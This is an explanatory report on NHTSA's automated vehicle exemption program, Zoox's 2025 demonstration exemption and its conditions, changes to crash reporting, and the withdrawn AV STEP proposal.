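# Zoox and NHTSA's Expanded Automated Vehicle Exemption Program

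## Federal safety standards and the 2025 opening of the exemption program to American-built vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, runs the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program (AVEP). The program lets companies operate self-driving vehicles on public roads even if the vehicles do not meet those standards, for purposes such as research and demonstration. It covered only imported vehicles until April 2025, when NHTSA opened it to vehicles built in the United States. In August 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, became the first to receive an exemption for American-built vehicles under the program. In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox a separate exemption, under a different section of the law, that let it charge fares.

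### Self-certification and the ban on noncompliant vehicles

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules on equipment and performance that cover areas such as brakes, lighting, mirrors and seat belts. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard and fixes a permanent label to the vehicle to show it. No US official checks this claim or approves the model before it goes on sale. Section 30115 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code prohibits a company from issuing the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA (2025) explained in its January proposal for AV STEP, an oversight program that it later withdrew, that a manufacturer that has certified a vehicle can sell it or drive it on public roads without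 any further step from the agency.

No FMVSS sets performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within its operating limits. (NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on such requirements.) A company can therefore fit an ADS to an otherwise compliant car without NHTSA's approval. The agency's oversight mostly begins once the car is on the road, through defect investigations and recalls. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors may need no federal exemption.

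Section 30112(a) of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks the certification. The interstate commerce provision matters for robotaxi companies because they keep their cars and sell rides. Congress evidently thought this provision covered road testing, because it wrote an exception for testing in 2015. A manufacturer may test a noncompliant vehicle if it agrees not to sell the vehicle afterwards and if it had already made and distributed certified vehicles in the United States before December 4, 2015. Newer companies with no such record cannot use this exception to test their prototypes.

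Many of the standards presuppose a driver. FMVSS No. 102 requires a display of the transmission's shift position, which a car without manual controls has nobody to read. FMVSS Nos. 103 and 104 require systems that defrost and wipe the windshield so that a person can see to drive; NHTSA has acknowledged, in proposing to change them, that these systems do not fulfill the same safety need when there are no manual controls. FMVSS No. 110 calls for a tire placard on the driver's side, and some vehicles no longer have one. The brake standard, No. 135, is a more serious matter. Nobody thinks a driverless car can do without good brakes, but the standard's definitions and test procedures need separate versions for vehicles with and without manual controls. NHTSA proposed amendments to all five standards between March and June 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments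 on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice of that July. The last volume of its research on the wider problem, which came out in December 2025, covered 23 standards. Until the amendments are final, a company whose car breaks one of these rules has to redesign the car or get an exemption. (It can also certify the car and defend its reading of the standards, and a dispute of that kind preceded Zoox's exemption.)

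### Two kinds of exemption

Section 30112(a) permits exemptions under sections 30113 and 30114. NHTSA calls exemptions under section 30113 "general" and those under section 30114(a) "special". This report uses the plainer names "commercial exemption" and "demonstration exemption", respectively, which describe what each allows.

| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 30114(a); for imports, also the regulations in 49 CFR Part 591 | Section 30113 and 49 CFR Part 555 |
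| Purpose | Research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show or display | Sale to consumers or other commercial deployment |
| What NHTSA must find | That the vehicle serves one of the seven purposes | That the exemption suits the public interest and the safety statute, and meets one of four statutory grounds |
| Public comment | The statute requires none | NHTSA must publish notice of the application and take comments |
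| Form of decision | A letter to the applicant, containing the terms | A Federal Register notice with reasons |
| Statutory limits | None on numbers or duration | For most grounds, 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months, for up to two years at a time |
| Fares | NHTSA's usual terms forbid them | Allowed, subject to NHTSA's terms |

The four grounds for a commercial exemption, in section 30113 of the U.S. Code, are these:

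1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production qualify, and the exemption can last three years.
2. The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
3. It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
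4. Compliance would stop the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles.

Applicants with self-driving vehicles have typically relied on at least one of the last three, each of which requires detailed safety evidence. A vehicle built under a grant generally remains exempt for its lifetime, even after the grant expires.

NHTSA prohibits all fares under a demonstration exemption as a matter of its own policy. In the January 2025 proposal, the agency wrote that section 30114(a) does not prohibit commercial activity, provided the vehicle serves a statutory purpose. It bans fares because it finds it hard to separate a company's research interest from its interest in revenue. NHTSA could relax that policy without new legislation, and AV STEP would have done so in part.

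Developers have used demonstration exemptions for imports far more than commercial exemptions. By January 2025, NHTSA had received fewer than five requests for commercial exemptions for ADS-equipped vehicles and had granted one, in 2020. It processed the first demonstration exemption for an ADS-equipped vehicle in 2016 and set up AVEP in 2018 to handle the growing number. Many of these exemptions covered a single vehicle. The vehicles often ran on a fixed route that NHTSA had reviewed turn by turn, and a company that wanted to add a stop might have to request an amendment.

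American-built vehicles were not eligible for the exemption program until 2025. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* reported that US companies had often built experimental cars overseas and shipped them back to qualify.

### The AV Framework of April 24, 2025

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new Automated Vehicle (AV) Framework on April 24, 2025 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework*, 2025). Its three principles are to prioritize the safety of AV operations already on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to innovation, and enable commercial deployment. Duffy presented it as part of a race with China. Alongside the framework, NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order and extended AVEP to domestic vehicles.

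The Standing General Order, which dates from 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system, meaning one that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or the companies themselves. The amended version took effect on June 16, 2025. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Announces First Actions Under Trump Administration's New Framework* (2025), a law firm's client alert, sets out the changes against the earlier text:

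- Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, where they previously had one, and no longer owe a follow-up report ten days later.
- A crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user triggers the five-day report only if a vehicle strikes that person. Previously it was enough that the person had influenced the driving of a vehicle in the crash.
- When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report will usually do, and a company with no crashes in a month files nothing.

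The new order also sets a new threshold for reporting minor crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from Sidley, another law firm, gives the example of a self-driving car hit by another vehicle, with damage under $1,000 and no injury or tow-away. The old order required the company to report that crash, but the new one does not. The company still has to report the crash if the self-driving car hits the other vehicle. Companies can now also ask NHTSA to keep three previously public details confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

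The order still yields a good deal of information. From June through December 2025, companies notified NHTSA of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving a Level 2 system. The agency's follow-up with those companies through July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. These figures do not show what the dropped reports would have added, which is the point the critics pressed.

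In an open letter from its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, NHTSA (2025) committed to begin accepting AVEP requests under section 30114(a) to exempt American-built vehicles for "non-commercial purposes that involve research or demonstration". Simshauser argued that these vehicles deserved the same opportunity as imports, noting that the agency had exempted 347 imported ADS-equipped vehicles for 295 projects across 31 states from 2016 through 2024. The program for imports has kept growing since. In July 2026, NHTSA reported that the totals through the end of 2025 had passed 460 vehicles and 360 projects, for over 40 applicants, in more than 130 cities but still 31 states. NHTSA had counted 293 vehicles through the end of 2023, so the program added 54 in 2024 and at least 113 in 2025.

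Transport Topics' *NHTSA Takes Initial Steps to Boost Self-Driving Vehicles* noted that federal rules directly conflicted with Tesla's plan to build large numbers of robotaxis without driver controls. Scientific American suggested that the letter might speed up the company's Cybercab. A demonstration exemption could put such cars on the road for tests, but under the letter's terms it could not support a paying service. For that, a company would still need a commercial exemption or a compliant car.

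### What industry and safety groups said

In *Statement on New NHTSA AV Framework* (2025), John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, called the announcement "unequivocally good – and overdue" and blamed government inaction for holding the technology back. He also wanted a full regulatory framework and a route to deployment, which a program for research and demonstration does not provide.

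Safety groups focused their criticism on the crash-reporting order. Condon (2025) reported in *The Trump administration is so hell-bent on winning the self-driving car race* that watchdogs had expected the administration to abolish the order rather than amend it. In Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the policy analyst Cooper Lohr called the amendment "a major missed opportunity" for doing nothing about companies that underreport crashes. Consumer Reports also objected that a Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported merely because the car needs a tow. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety said that minor crashes can be an early sign of a safety problem, in a statement the group published with Hawkins (2025), *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes*. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and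 Auto Safety, told Scientific American that transparency about how these vehicles perform on public roads is "essential".

Much of this applies more to cars with a human at the wheel, like Tesla's, than to robotaxis. Companies must still report tow-aways of ADS-equipped vehicles within five days. The confidentiality provision probably matters more for a driverless fleet, because it covers the details that would let an outsider work out why a crash happened.

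Skeptics told Scientific American that more exemption applications could overstretch NHTSA after budget cuts and layoffs, especially if hundreds of robotaxis arrived at once. NHTSA's account of AVEP supports this concern. Up to 2024, the program had handled little more than one vehicle per project, and in January 2025 the agency acknowledged that its detailed, iterative review was less efficient for larger operations. NHTSA had designed AV STEP to handle those operations, but AV STEP was still only a proposal when the agency opened AVEP to domestic fleets.

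### The legal basis for domestic exemptions

NHTSA's argument begins with the statute's text. Section 30114(a) allows the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA, to exempt "a motor vehicle" from section 30112(a) on terms necessary for the seven purposes, and it does not mention where the vehicle was built. Section 30112(a) covers manufacture and sale as well as import, so the power to exempt vehicles from it naturally includes domestic ones. NHTSA also pointed out that it applies the neighboring subsection, on replica cars, to both American and foreign vehicles.

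The textual argument seems stronger than the argument from history, which is that Congress had only imports in mind. Congress added the provision in 1988, and by NHTSA's account the wording arose to refine exemptions that the agency was already issuing for imports with the Customs Service. NHTSA then wrote its implementing regulations, Part 591, for imports alone. But Congress did not write that limit into the statute, and Part 591 covers only one use of NHTSA's power and does not settle how far that power extends.

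NHTSA's position is that Part 591 does not cover domestic vehicles, so the agency decides their applications one at a time under the statute itself, following the practice it developed for imports. It exchanges questions with the applicant, then issues a letter that grants or refuses the exemption and sets the terms. It is also preparing a rule (RIN 2127-AM14) to add the procedure to its regulations.

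An obvious objection is that NHTSA needed a rulemaking to open the exemption program to American-built vehicles. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a new binding rule in draft and take comments before adopting it. In January 2025, NHTSA described its exemption process as "currently only for imported vehicles" and said it was undertaking a rulemaking to create an equivalent for domestic ones. Three months later, its chief counsel made the change by letter, with immediate effect.

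NHTSA has a fair answer to this objection. In the letter, it told companies that it would now consider their applications, but it did not amend any regulation or exempt any vehicle. The Act's requirement does not cover general statements of policy, which the letter closely resembles. Congress also required public notice and comment for each commercial exemption under section 30113, but not for exemptions under the adjacent section 30114(a). The objection is stronger as a complaint about openness. Rulemaking would let outsiders argue over what counts as a demonstration, or how many vehicles a demonstration needs. Without it, NHTSA offers applicants an optional template and decides what information to release to the public.

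The safety groups did not press the procedural objection in the statements quoted above. Sidley observed that no specific regulation covered domestic exemptions, but did not suggest that this made them unlawful. The groups' silence is a little surprising, because they had fought over public comment before. In 2019 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Center for Auto Safety, Consumer Reports and others petitioned NHTSA to keep requiring that applications for commercial exemptions be complete before it opened them to comment, and the agency refused, as the Consumer Federation of America (2020) recounted. Demonstration exemptions have no comment period.

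In its Federal Register notice of July 31, 2026, fifteen months after the letter, NHTSA was still developing a proposed rule and mainly requested comments on its guidance for commercial exemptions. It also wrote that it had "received and granted" requests for ADS-equipped vehicles built in the United States. The plural suggests that other companies may have followed Zoox, but NHTSA named none, and the only grant it cited was Zoox's, from August 2025. Section 30114(a) does not require it to publish any other grants.

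## The August 2025 Zoox exemption and its conditions

The August 2025 exemption ended a three-year dispute over whether Zoox had lawfully certified its robotaxi, though NHTSA never ruled on that question. The agency allowed Zoox to run the cars as a demonstration, closed its investigation the same day, and required the company to remove or cover its claims that the cars met federal standards.

### The vehicle and its certification

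Zoox designed its electric robotaxi to carry passengers without a driver. The car has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, pedals, mirrors or windshield wipers. It steers with all four wheels and can travel in either direction. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor) cover 200 meters on every side, according to a letter from Zoox (2025) to the California Public Utilities Commission.

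On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified the vehicle and fixed the label to it. NHTSA had doubts, because the company's own publicity showed a car without the usual equipment. On September 6 the agency issued a Special Order, a demand for information that a company must answer under oath. Many of its questions turned on plain wording. FMVSS No. 104 provides that "each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system", and in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* the agency asked whether the Zoox vehicle had one. It also quoted a tweet in which the company had explained that cars need wipers but "Zoox isn't a car". (Zoox then told NHTSA that it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car.)

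Zoox (2022) replied in November that the standards should be read by their purpose. The statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance, so Zoox argued that NHTSA should not use one to dictate a design. Where a rule seemed to require a manual control, the company asked what safety need the rule served and whether a car with no human driver still had that need. Zoox had some precedents for this approach. In 1999, NHTSA considered a hybrid car with start/stop technology that the wording of FMVSS No. 102 appeared to rule out, and read the standard as covering only a start by the driver. In 2016, it accepted that a car could apply its own brake where another standard referred to the brake being "depressed". Zoox also cited a 2020 notice in which NHTSA agreed that a company could certify a vehicle that the official test procedures do not fit. By its own account, Zoox used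 NHTSA's published tests unchanged for 20 standards, adjusted them slightly for four, and wrote its own procedures for applying the controls in three.

NHTSA read the standards more literally, as requiring certain hand and foot controls and visibility aids such as wipers and mirrors even in a car without a driver. NHTSA seems to have the stronger argument on wipers and mirrors. The 2020 notice concerned how a company may test its vehicle, not whether it may leave out equipment that a standard names, and in the hybrid case NHTSA did the reinterpreting itself. Zoox's argument is stronger on brakes, where the car can stop but has no pedal.

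NHTSA opened audit query AQ23001 on March 3, 2023, to examine the process and data behind Zoox's certification. The agency's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2023), listed one vehicle and raised concerns that Zoox might have relied on its own test procedures and might have decided for itself that some standards did not apply. The query eventually covered 64 vehicles.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected Zoox vehicles at a company facility in Las Vegas. Their December report documented apparent noncompliance with eight standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post story based on public records requests. The missing steering wheel was not among the findings because NHTSA had amended the relevant rules in 2022. Most of the findings concerned equipment that a computer does not use, but the inspectors also found that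 the windshields were not made of the required type of glass, which could matter in a crash. Zoox answered that its discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, which make sense only for human drivers. That is a fair answer for those four items, but it does not address the glass.

### The request and the grant

Zoox applied for an exemption on June 5, 2025, without conceding that its earlier certification was wrong. Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified the vehicles in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". Zoox added that NHTSA could have settled the matter by interpreting its own standards, though it understood that the agency saw an exemption as the only way to do so. Zoox expected to keep its cars on public roads while NHTSA considered the request, and expected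 a grant to resolve the audit query.

The company asked for at least 52 weeks to give rides to an invited group of people in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It planned to add Austin and Miami later. It offered to take no revenue directly from fares through its app, but quoted the AV STEP proposal to point out that NHTSA could allow some commercial activity.

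NHTSA granted the request in 60 days for the three places where Zoox already operated. The agency closed the audit query because Zoox had applied for and received an exemption, according to its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025). In the summary, NHTSA repeated that its inspectors had found "multiple apparent noncompliances", but it made no final finding and mentioned no penalty. The exemption excluded certain 2023 vehicles, which Zoox had taken off public roads.

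NHTSA also called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles "rather than seeking an available exemption". The criticism is a little harsh, because in 2022 the agency did not yet offer demonstration exemptions for American-built vehicles, so Zoox could only have sought a commercial one. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that General Motors and Ford had asked to deploy cars without steering wheels and brake pedals, waited for years, and then withdrew their requests.

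### The 28 conditions

NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to the exemption in its letter of August 4. The exemption lasted one year and covered only the vehicles listed in an appendix. Zoox had to ask again before running any other vehicle, even one of the same model. It could not sell or transfer the vehicles without authorization. It also could not charge revenue-generating fares, which NHTSA defined more broadly than Zoox had in its request, to include delivery subscriptions and fees built into the price of delivered goods. Within 15 days of the end of the exemption, Zoox had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles, or that it would keep them off public roads.

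The cars could use only the routes and areas in a second appendix, on roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County. NHTSA barred them from operating in heavy rain, snow, hail, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, and on icy, flooded or debris-covered roads. Following this rule depends on Zoox detecting the conditions in time, and in July 2026 it recalled its software over a possible failure to detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). A car could briefly depart from its route or conditions to react safely to an emergency. Zoox needed permission for any planned change in how the cars operated and had to give NHTSA at least 45 days to respond.

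Much of the letter concerns the people who supervise the cars remotely. Zoox could run the cars only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive and ready to make each car stop or pull over. Remote assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", help the car without steering it. NHTSA allowed remote driving only for short operations such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle, so Zoox had evidently overstated the case when it told the Washington Post in March 2025 that a human driver could never operate the robotaxi. Zoox also had to have field staff available to go to any car and move it to safety, and had to train and monitor both the field staff and the remote assistants.

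At first, Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the vehicles at once. To lift the limit, it had to submit its reports for one full month of operation, provide certain performance data for August, and meet with NHTSA and "reasonably" consider its feedback. Zoox did not also need NHTSA's approval. The August report was due on September 15, so if August counted as a full month, the limit may have lasted only about six weeks.

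Zoox had to use labels or messages inside and outside each car to warn riders that the car was exempt from federal safety standards. Inside, it also had to tell them that the car was a demonstration vehicle and that they should fasten their seat belts. Zoox had to inform members of the public about the demonstration and the exemption before they boarded. Children under eight could not ride, and older minors had to ride with an adult.

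Besides submitting the incident notices and monthly reports described below, Zoox had to tell NHTSA within 72 hours if a substantially similar Zoox vehicle injured someone abroad. It also had to forward the periodic safety reports it gave to state and local authorities, file an annual report on the status of each car, and let NHTSA inspect the cars on request.

NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion, whether over a safety concern or because Zoox had broken a condition. This gave the agency a quicker remedy than it has against makers of certified cars.

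### A worked example: a stalled car in San Francisco

Suppose that on Tuesday, March 10, 2026, a Zoox car stops in a travel lane in San Francisco and cannot continue without help. After three minutes, field staff arrive and drive it away using the remote controls. Condition 18 required Zoox to notify NHTSA of any stop in a travel lane that lasted more than two minutes because the car needed outside help, and of any recovery from a travel lane by people who were not already on board. This incident meets both criteria. The table compares it with one in which the car has also struck a cyclist.

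| Duty | The car stops and staff recover it | The car has also struck a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice (condition 18) | By March 17, five business days later | By March 11, one business day later |
| Further details, as soon as practicable (condition 18) | Whether the ADS was engaged, and any steps to prevent a repeat | The same, plus video of the whole event, a list of other footage and sensor views, and any police report Zoox obtains |
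| Monthly report (condition 20) | By April 15 | By April 15, with hard braking added if it passed the threshold |
| Video (condition 22) | Keep for at least four months and provide on request | The same, although condition 18 already requires Zoox to send video |
| Standing General Order | No report, because there was no crash | A separate crash report within five days |

The stop could appear in the monthly report for several reasons. Zoox must report when the ADS disengages because field staff take over at an unplanned place, when a remote assistant gives unplanned guidance, and when the car tries to reach a "minimal risk condition" (here, a safe stop). It must also report any loss of connection to the operations center that lasts more than 15 seconds, and any braking that exceeds 0.5 g or 95% of the maximum that the car or its ADS can manage, whichever is lower. For each event, Zoox gives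 the time, location, weather, speed and software version, and describes what happened.

Condition 22 requires the video to show what is ahead of and behind the car, with a date and time stamp, at a resolution of at least 640 by 480 pixels and at least 15 frames per second. Zoox has to provide the video only on request, so NHTSA might never see it if the car merely stalled.

If a remote assistant got the car moving again after only 90 seconds, and nobody was at risk, Zoox would not have to file an incident notice but would record the help in its monthly report. This arrangement seems reasonable because NHTSA learns quickly about stops that block traffic and can still count the minor ones, which may better show how often the software needs a person.

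### What the public cannot see

The public would probably learn of the cyclist but not of the stalled car. NHTSA publishes data from crash reports under the Standing General Order, but it did not promise in the letter to publish anything that Zoox sent under the exemption. None of the monthly reports appears to be public, and neither do the mileage figures that Zoox had to give for each vehicle every month. Zoox releases its own totals, and eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* reported the company's claim of nearly two million driverless miles. Without the monthly figures, an outsider cannot work out how the rate of crashes or stoppages changed over the year, or compare cities on the same basis.

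NHTSA also withheld parts of the letter because Zoox had asked it to treat them as confidential business information. The public version omits both appendices, which contain the list of vehicles and the exact routes. NHTSA blacked out all of condition 8, along with details of the remote driving rules, the software version, and the name of the data that Zoox had to supply before running more than 50 cars. The public text sets no limit on how many cars one remote assistant may watch. Condition 8 may contain one, since it appears among the rules on remote staff, but that is a guess.

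A company can have good reasons to keep its software version or the details of its remote controls secret. Keeping the list of vehicles secret is harder to justify, because the vehicles carry passengers on public streets and have labels announcing the exemption.

### Reactions to the grant

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the exemption "a win-win for safety and innovation" in NHTSA's August 6 announcement. Peter Simshauser, the agency's chief counsel, promised other companies a "speedy review". Zoox welcomed the chance to move past its discussions with the agency, according to a statement carried by The American Bazaar.

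The law firm Husch Blackwell was also enthusiastic. Its client alert *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) called the grant a "regulatory breakthrough" and said that Zoox's recent recalls and software updates had satisfied NHTSA's expectations. Zoox had recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025, after an empty robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. But NHTSA did not mention the recalls when it explained why it was closing the audit query, which concerned certification rather than driving.

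Most of the independent criticism had come in March, when the inspection report came out. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Washington Post that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called the windshield glass "a big screwup" and asked what other problems only a crash test would reveal. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, said the findings did not necessarily mean that the car was unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software drove. Neither Reuters nor InsideEVs quoted a safety advocate or an independent engineer in its report on the August exemption.

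The outcome fits Koopman's description fairly well. Zoox put its cars on public roads based on its own reading of the rules, kept them there after federal inspectors disagreed, and then received permission with no announced penalty. In return, it accepted far closer supervision than a company with certified cars would face. NHTSA promised to keep monitoring the vehicles and to act again if necessary, but did not publicly explain what it had concluded about the glass.

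Wansley had also questioned how California could let Zoox keep testing, since state rules require autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards or have an exemption. The August grant resolved this, but Zoox still had to correct an earlier statement to the California Public Utilities Commission. On December 19, 2024, the month of the critical inspection report, it had told the commission that the robotaxi "is certified to all applicable" federal standards, and the commission renewed Zoox's permits two days later. On August 14, 2025, Zoox sent the commission an updated request that cited the exemption instead.

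The exemption let Zoox offer free rides in three places, in cars on an approved list, but did not let it run a commercial service. Some press accounts made it sound broader. Chiem (2025), in *Feds Give Amazon's Zoox Robotaxis Green Light*, wrote that Zoox had received federal approval "to deploy fleets of robotaxis". The American Bazaar expected the exemption to allow a service in Las Vegas, then the Bay Area, Austin, Miami, Los Angeles and Atlanta. NHTSA does not certify vehicles, and it had just told Zoox to stop presenting these as compliant, but Shepardson wrote that the agency had "certified" them for demonstration use.

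*Amazon’s Zoox Taxi Is Clear To Operate Without A Steering Wheel* (Dnistran, 2025) correctly reported that the exemption did not allow commercial operation, but it gave 64 as the number of exempted cars on the road. That figure was the total for the audit query and included the 2023 vehicles that Zoox had retired. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* more carefully called the number unclear.

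### Growth of the fleet and expiry

The demonstration fleet had reached 105 vehicles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Condition 1 leaves two explanations for the growth. The original appendix may have listed cars that Zoox had not yet put on the road, since the request covered the 2026 model year as well as 2024, or NHTSA may have approved more cars later. No later letter to Zoox appears to be public, although some of the unnamed grants NHTSA mentioned in July 2026 could have been for more Zoox cars.

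The same uncertainty applies to new cities. According to eWeek, Zoox began expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco in March 2026 and said it would start on a small scale in Austin and Miami. The company needed NHTSA's permission to run the exempted cars in Texas or Florida, and probably also to expand its existing service areas, unless the original routes already allowed for it. In July, Smart Cities Dive still described Austin and Miami as the next two cities for Zoox's public service.

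The exemption expired on August 4, 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have renewed it. Zoox had little need for a renewal because its two-year commercial exemption had taken effect on July 31 (NHTSA, 2026). Axios reported that Zoox could convert the demonstration fleet to paid service. NHTSA had prepared for this by giving its administrator the power to exempt certain vehicles a company had already built. Under the 2025 letter, Zoox otherwise had until August 19 to show that it had exported or destroyed the cars or taken them off the road.

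## AV STEP, the proposed oversight program that was withdrawn

Nearly seven months before NHTSA set Zoox's conditions in a letter to the company, it proposed AV STEP, a regulation that would have let any robotaxi company apply for a similar exemption and do some commercial business under it. In return, participating companies would have had to accept an outside review of their safety work and let NHTSA publish much more about their operations.

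NHTSA published the proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), on January 15, in the last week of the Biden administration, and took comments until March 17. The agency had discussed the idea publicly for some time. Smart Cities Dive had quoted Ann Carlson, when she was NHTSA's acting administrator, as expecting the program to "open up a wealth of data".

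### Who could join

Vehicle manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators, and system integrators (companies that fit an ADS into a vehicle) could apply. They had to keep operational control of the cars, which ruled out privately owned ones. NHTSA also excluded Level 2 systems.

AV STEP would have been voluntary, so a company whose cars already met the federal standards could have applied or kept operating without joining. NHTSA hoped such companies would join to win public trust, or because insurers, state regulators and business partners would value federal oversight. But it cautioned that acceptance "would not be an assurance of safety".

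The program had two levels. Step 1 was for vehicles that always ran with "fallback personnel", people trained to supervise a prototype continuously and take control when necessary, from inside the car or remotely. Step 2 was for vehicles that ran without them at least some of the time. A company could start at either level. Remote assistants who only advise a car did not count as fallback personnel, so Zoox's robotaxi would have belonged in Step 2.

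NHTSA proposed to bar members of the public from riding whenever a car relied on fallback personnel. Under this rule, a company could have carried passengers in a car with nobody at the controls but not in one that relied on a safety driver. NHTSA reasoned that a system that still needs such a person has known limitations or needs more validation, and that the person may not stay attentive. It asked for comments on whether the ban was right.

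### What an application had to contain

The proposal required each application to begin with 14 basic items about the operation, including the car's sensors, the data it records, and any use of remote driving. The company also had to fill in a "Location Sheet" for each place where it wanted to operate, giving the boundaries, the maximum number of vehicles, the car's top speed, the conditions it was designed for, and whether it would carry the public. Because a slow car in fast traffic can be a hazard, the sheet also had to identify the roads where the speed limit differed most from the speed the ADS was allowed to drive. A company could have expanded by adding sheets, which would have spared NHTSA much of the turn-by-turn review it was doing under AVEP.

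The company also had to explain how its cars would behave in certain situations:

- how the ADS follows traffic laws, and any conditions in which its design allows it to break them
- how it responds to police, emergency crews and construction workers
- what the car does when the ADS cannot continue, who then responds, and how quickly
- how passengers, including those with disabilities, get in, communicate with staff and get out safely

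A data governance plan had to cover who could see the data, how the company would catch errors in it, and what it would do after a security breach.

The most demanding requirement was an independent assessment. NHTSA believed that no available test could prove an ADS was safe, so it proposed to look at how carefully the company had reached its own safety decisions. An outside assessor would pick the industry standards relevant to the system and decide whether the company met each one fully, partly or not at all. The assessor would also review the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The assessor would check, among other things, whether the company had identified the hazards and whether the software tools it used to predict performance were accurate.

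The assessment also covered management. NHTSA wanted to know whether executives tacitly discouraged staff from reporting problems, and how long it would take to clear a disabled car from the road. It suggested that assessors might also look at shift lengths and the number of vehicles each remote assistant handled. For a Step 1 operation, the assessor could count on fallback personnel to cover weaknesses in the software, but at Step 2 the software had to be adequate without them.

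A company might shop around for a friendly assessor. NHTSA proposed to reject an assessment if the assessor had a financial stake in an interested party, if an interested party owned or controlled the assessor, or if the fee depended on the result. Applicants also had to disclose any other assessments they had started, including unfinished ones, and explain what they had done about each of the assessor's recommendations. These rules would have caught the cruder abuses, although an assessor hoping for repeat business might still have been lenient with a client. NHTSA planned to treat the findings as "informative but not determinative".

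After a three-phase review, NHTSA would issue the company a Final Determination Letter setting the permitted locations and uses, the duration, and the maximum number of vehicles. NHTSA could raise that maximum as the company met performance benchmarks or lower it if concerns arose. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025), a law firm's summary, listed the letter among the proposal's most notable features.

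### Reports and publication

Participants would have filed periodic reports, reports triggered by particular events, and reports on changes to their operations. The subjects ranged from exactly where a vehicle operated to its violations of traffic safety laws, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*. For some subjects, applicants would have proposed the measure or the reporting threshold themselves, subject to NHTSA's review. This made sense when nobody knew which measures best tracked safety, but it could have kept the public from comparing one company's figures with another's.

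NHTSA complained in the proposal that there was "sparse public information about basic facts", such as how many self-driving vehicles were on public roads and where. It planned to publish a regularly updated list of applicants and participants, most of the 14 basic items, and summaries of each car's operating conditions and of the limits on remote driving. It would also publish the date each application reached each stage of review. In its announcement, NHTSA said that municipalities, researchers and policymakers, among others, would benefit.

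### The exemptions and the question of fares

AV STEP would have handled exemptions under section 30114(a) for vehicles built in the United States as well as for imports. NHTSA proposed to put the procedures in a new Part 597 of its regulations. It also proposed to amend Part 595, which deals with a separate prohibition on companies knowingly disabling safety equipment that a standard requires. Some developers feared that fitting an ADS to a certified car might do this, so NHTSA proposed a way to get an exemption without deciding whether they were right.

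NHTSA expected companies to keep using AVEP for early prototypes and to keep using commercial exemptions for mature vehicles, especially those meant for sale. AV STEP would serve vehicles in the later stages of development that were still under their developers' control. The agency wrote that these vehicles "could begin to engage in some types of commercial operations" if this did not undermine the public purposes of the exemption.

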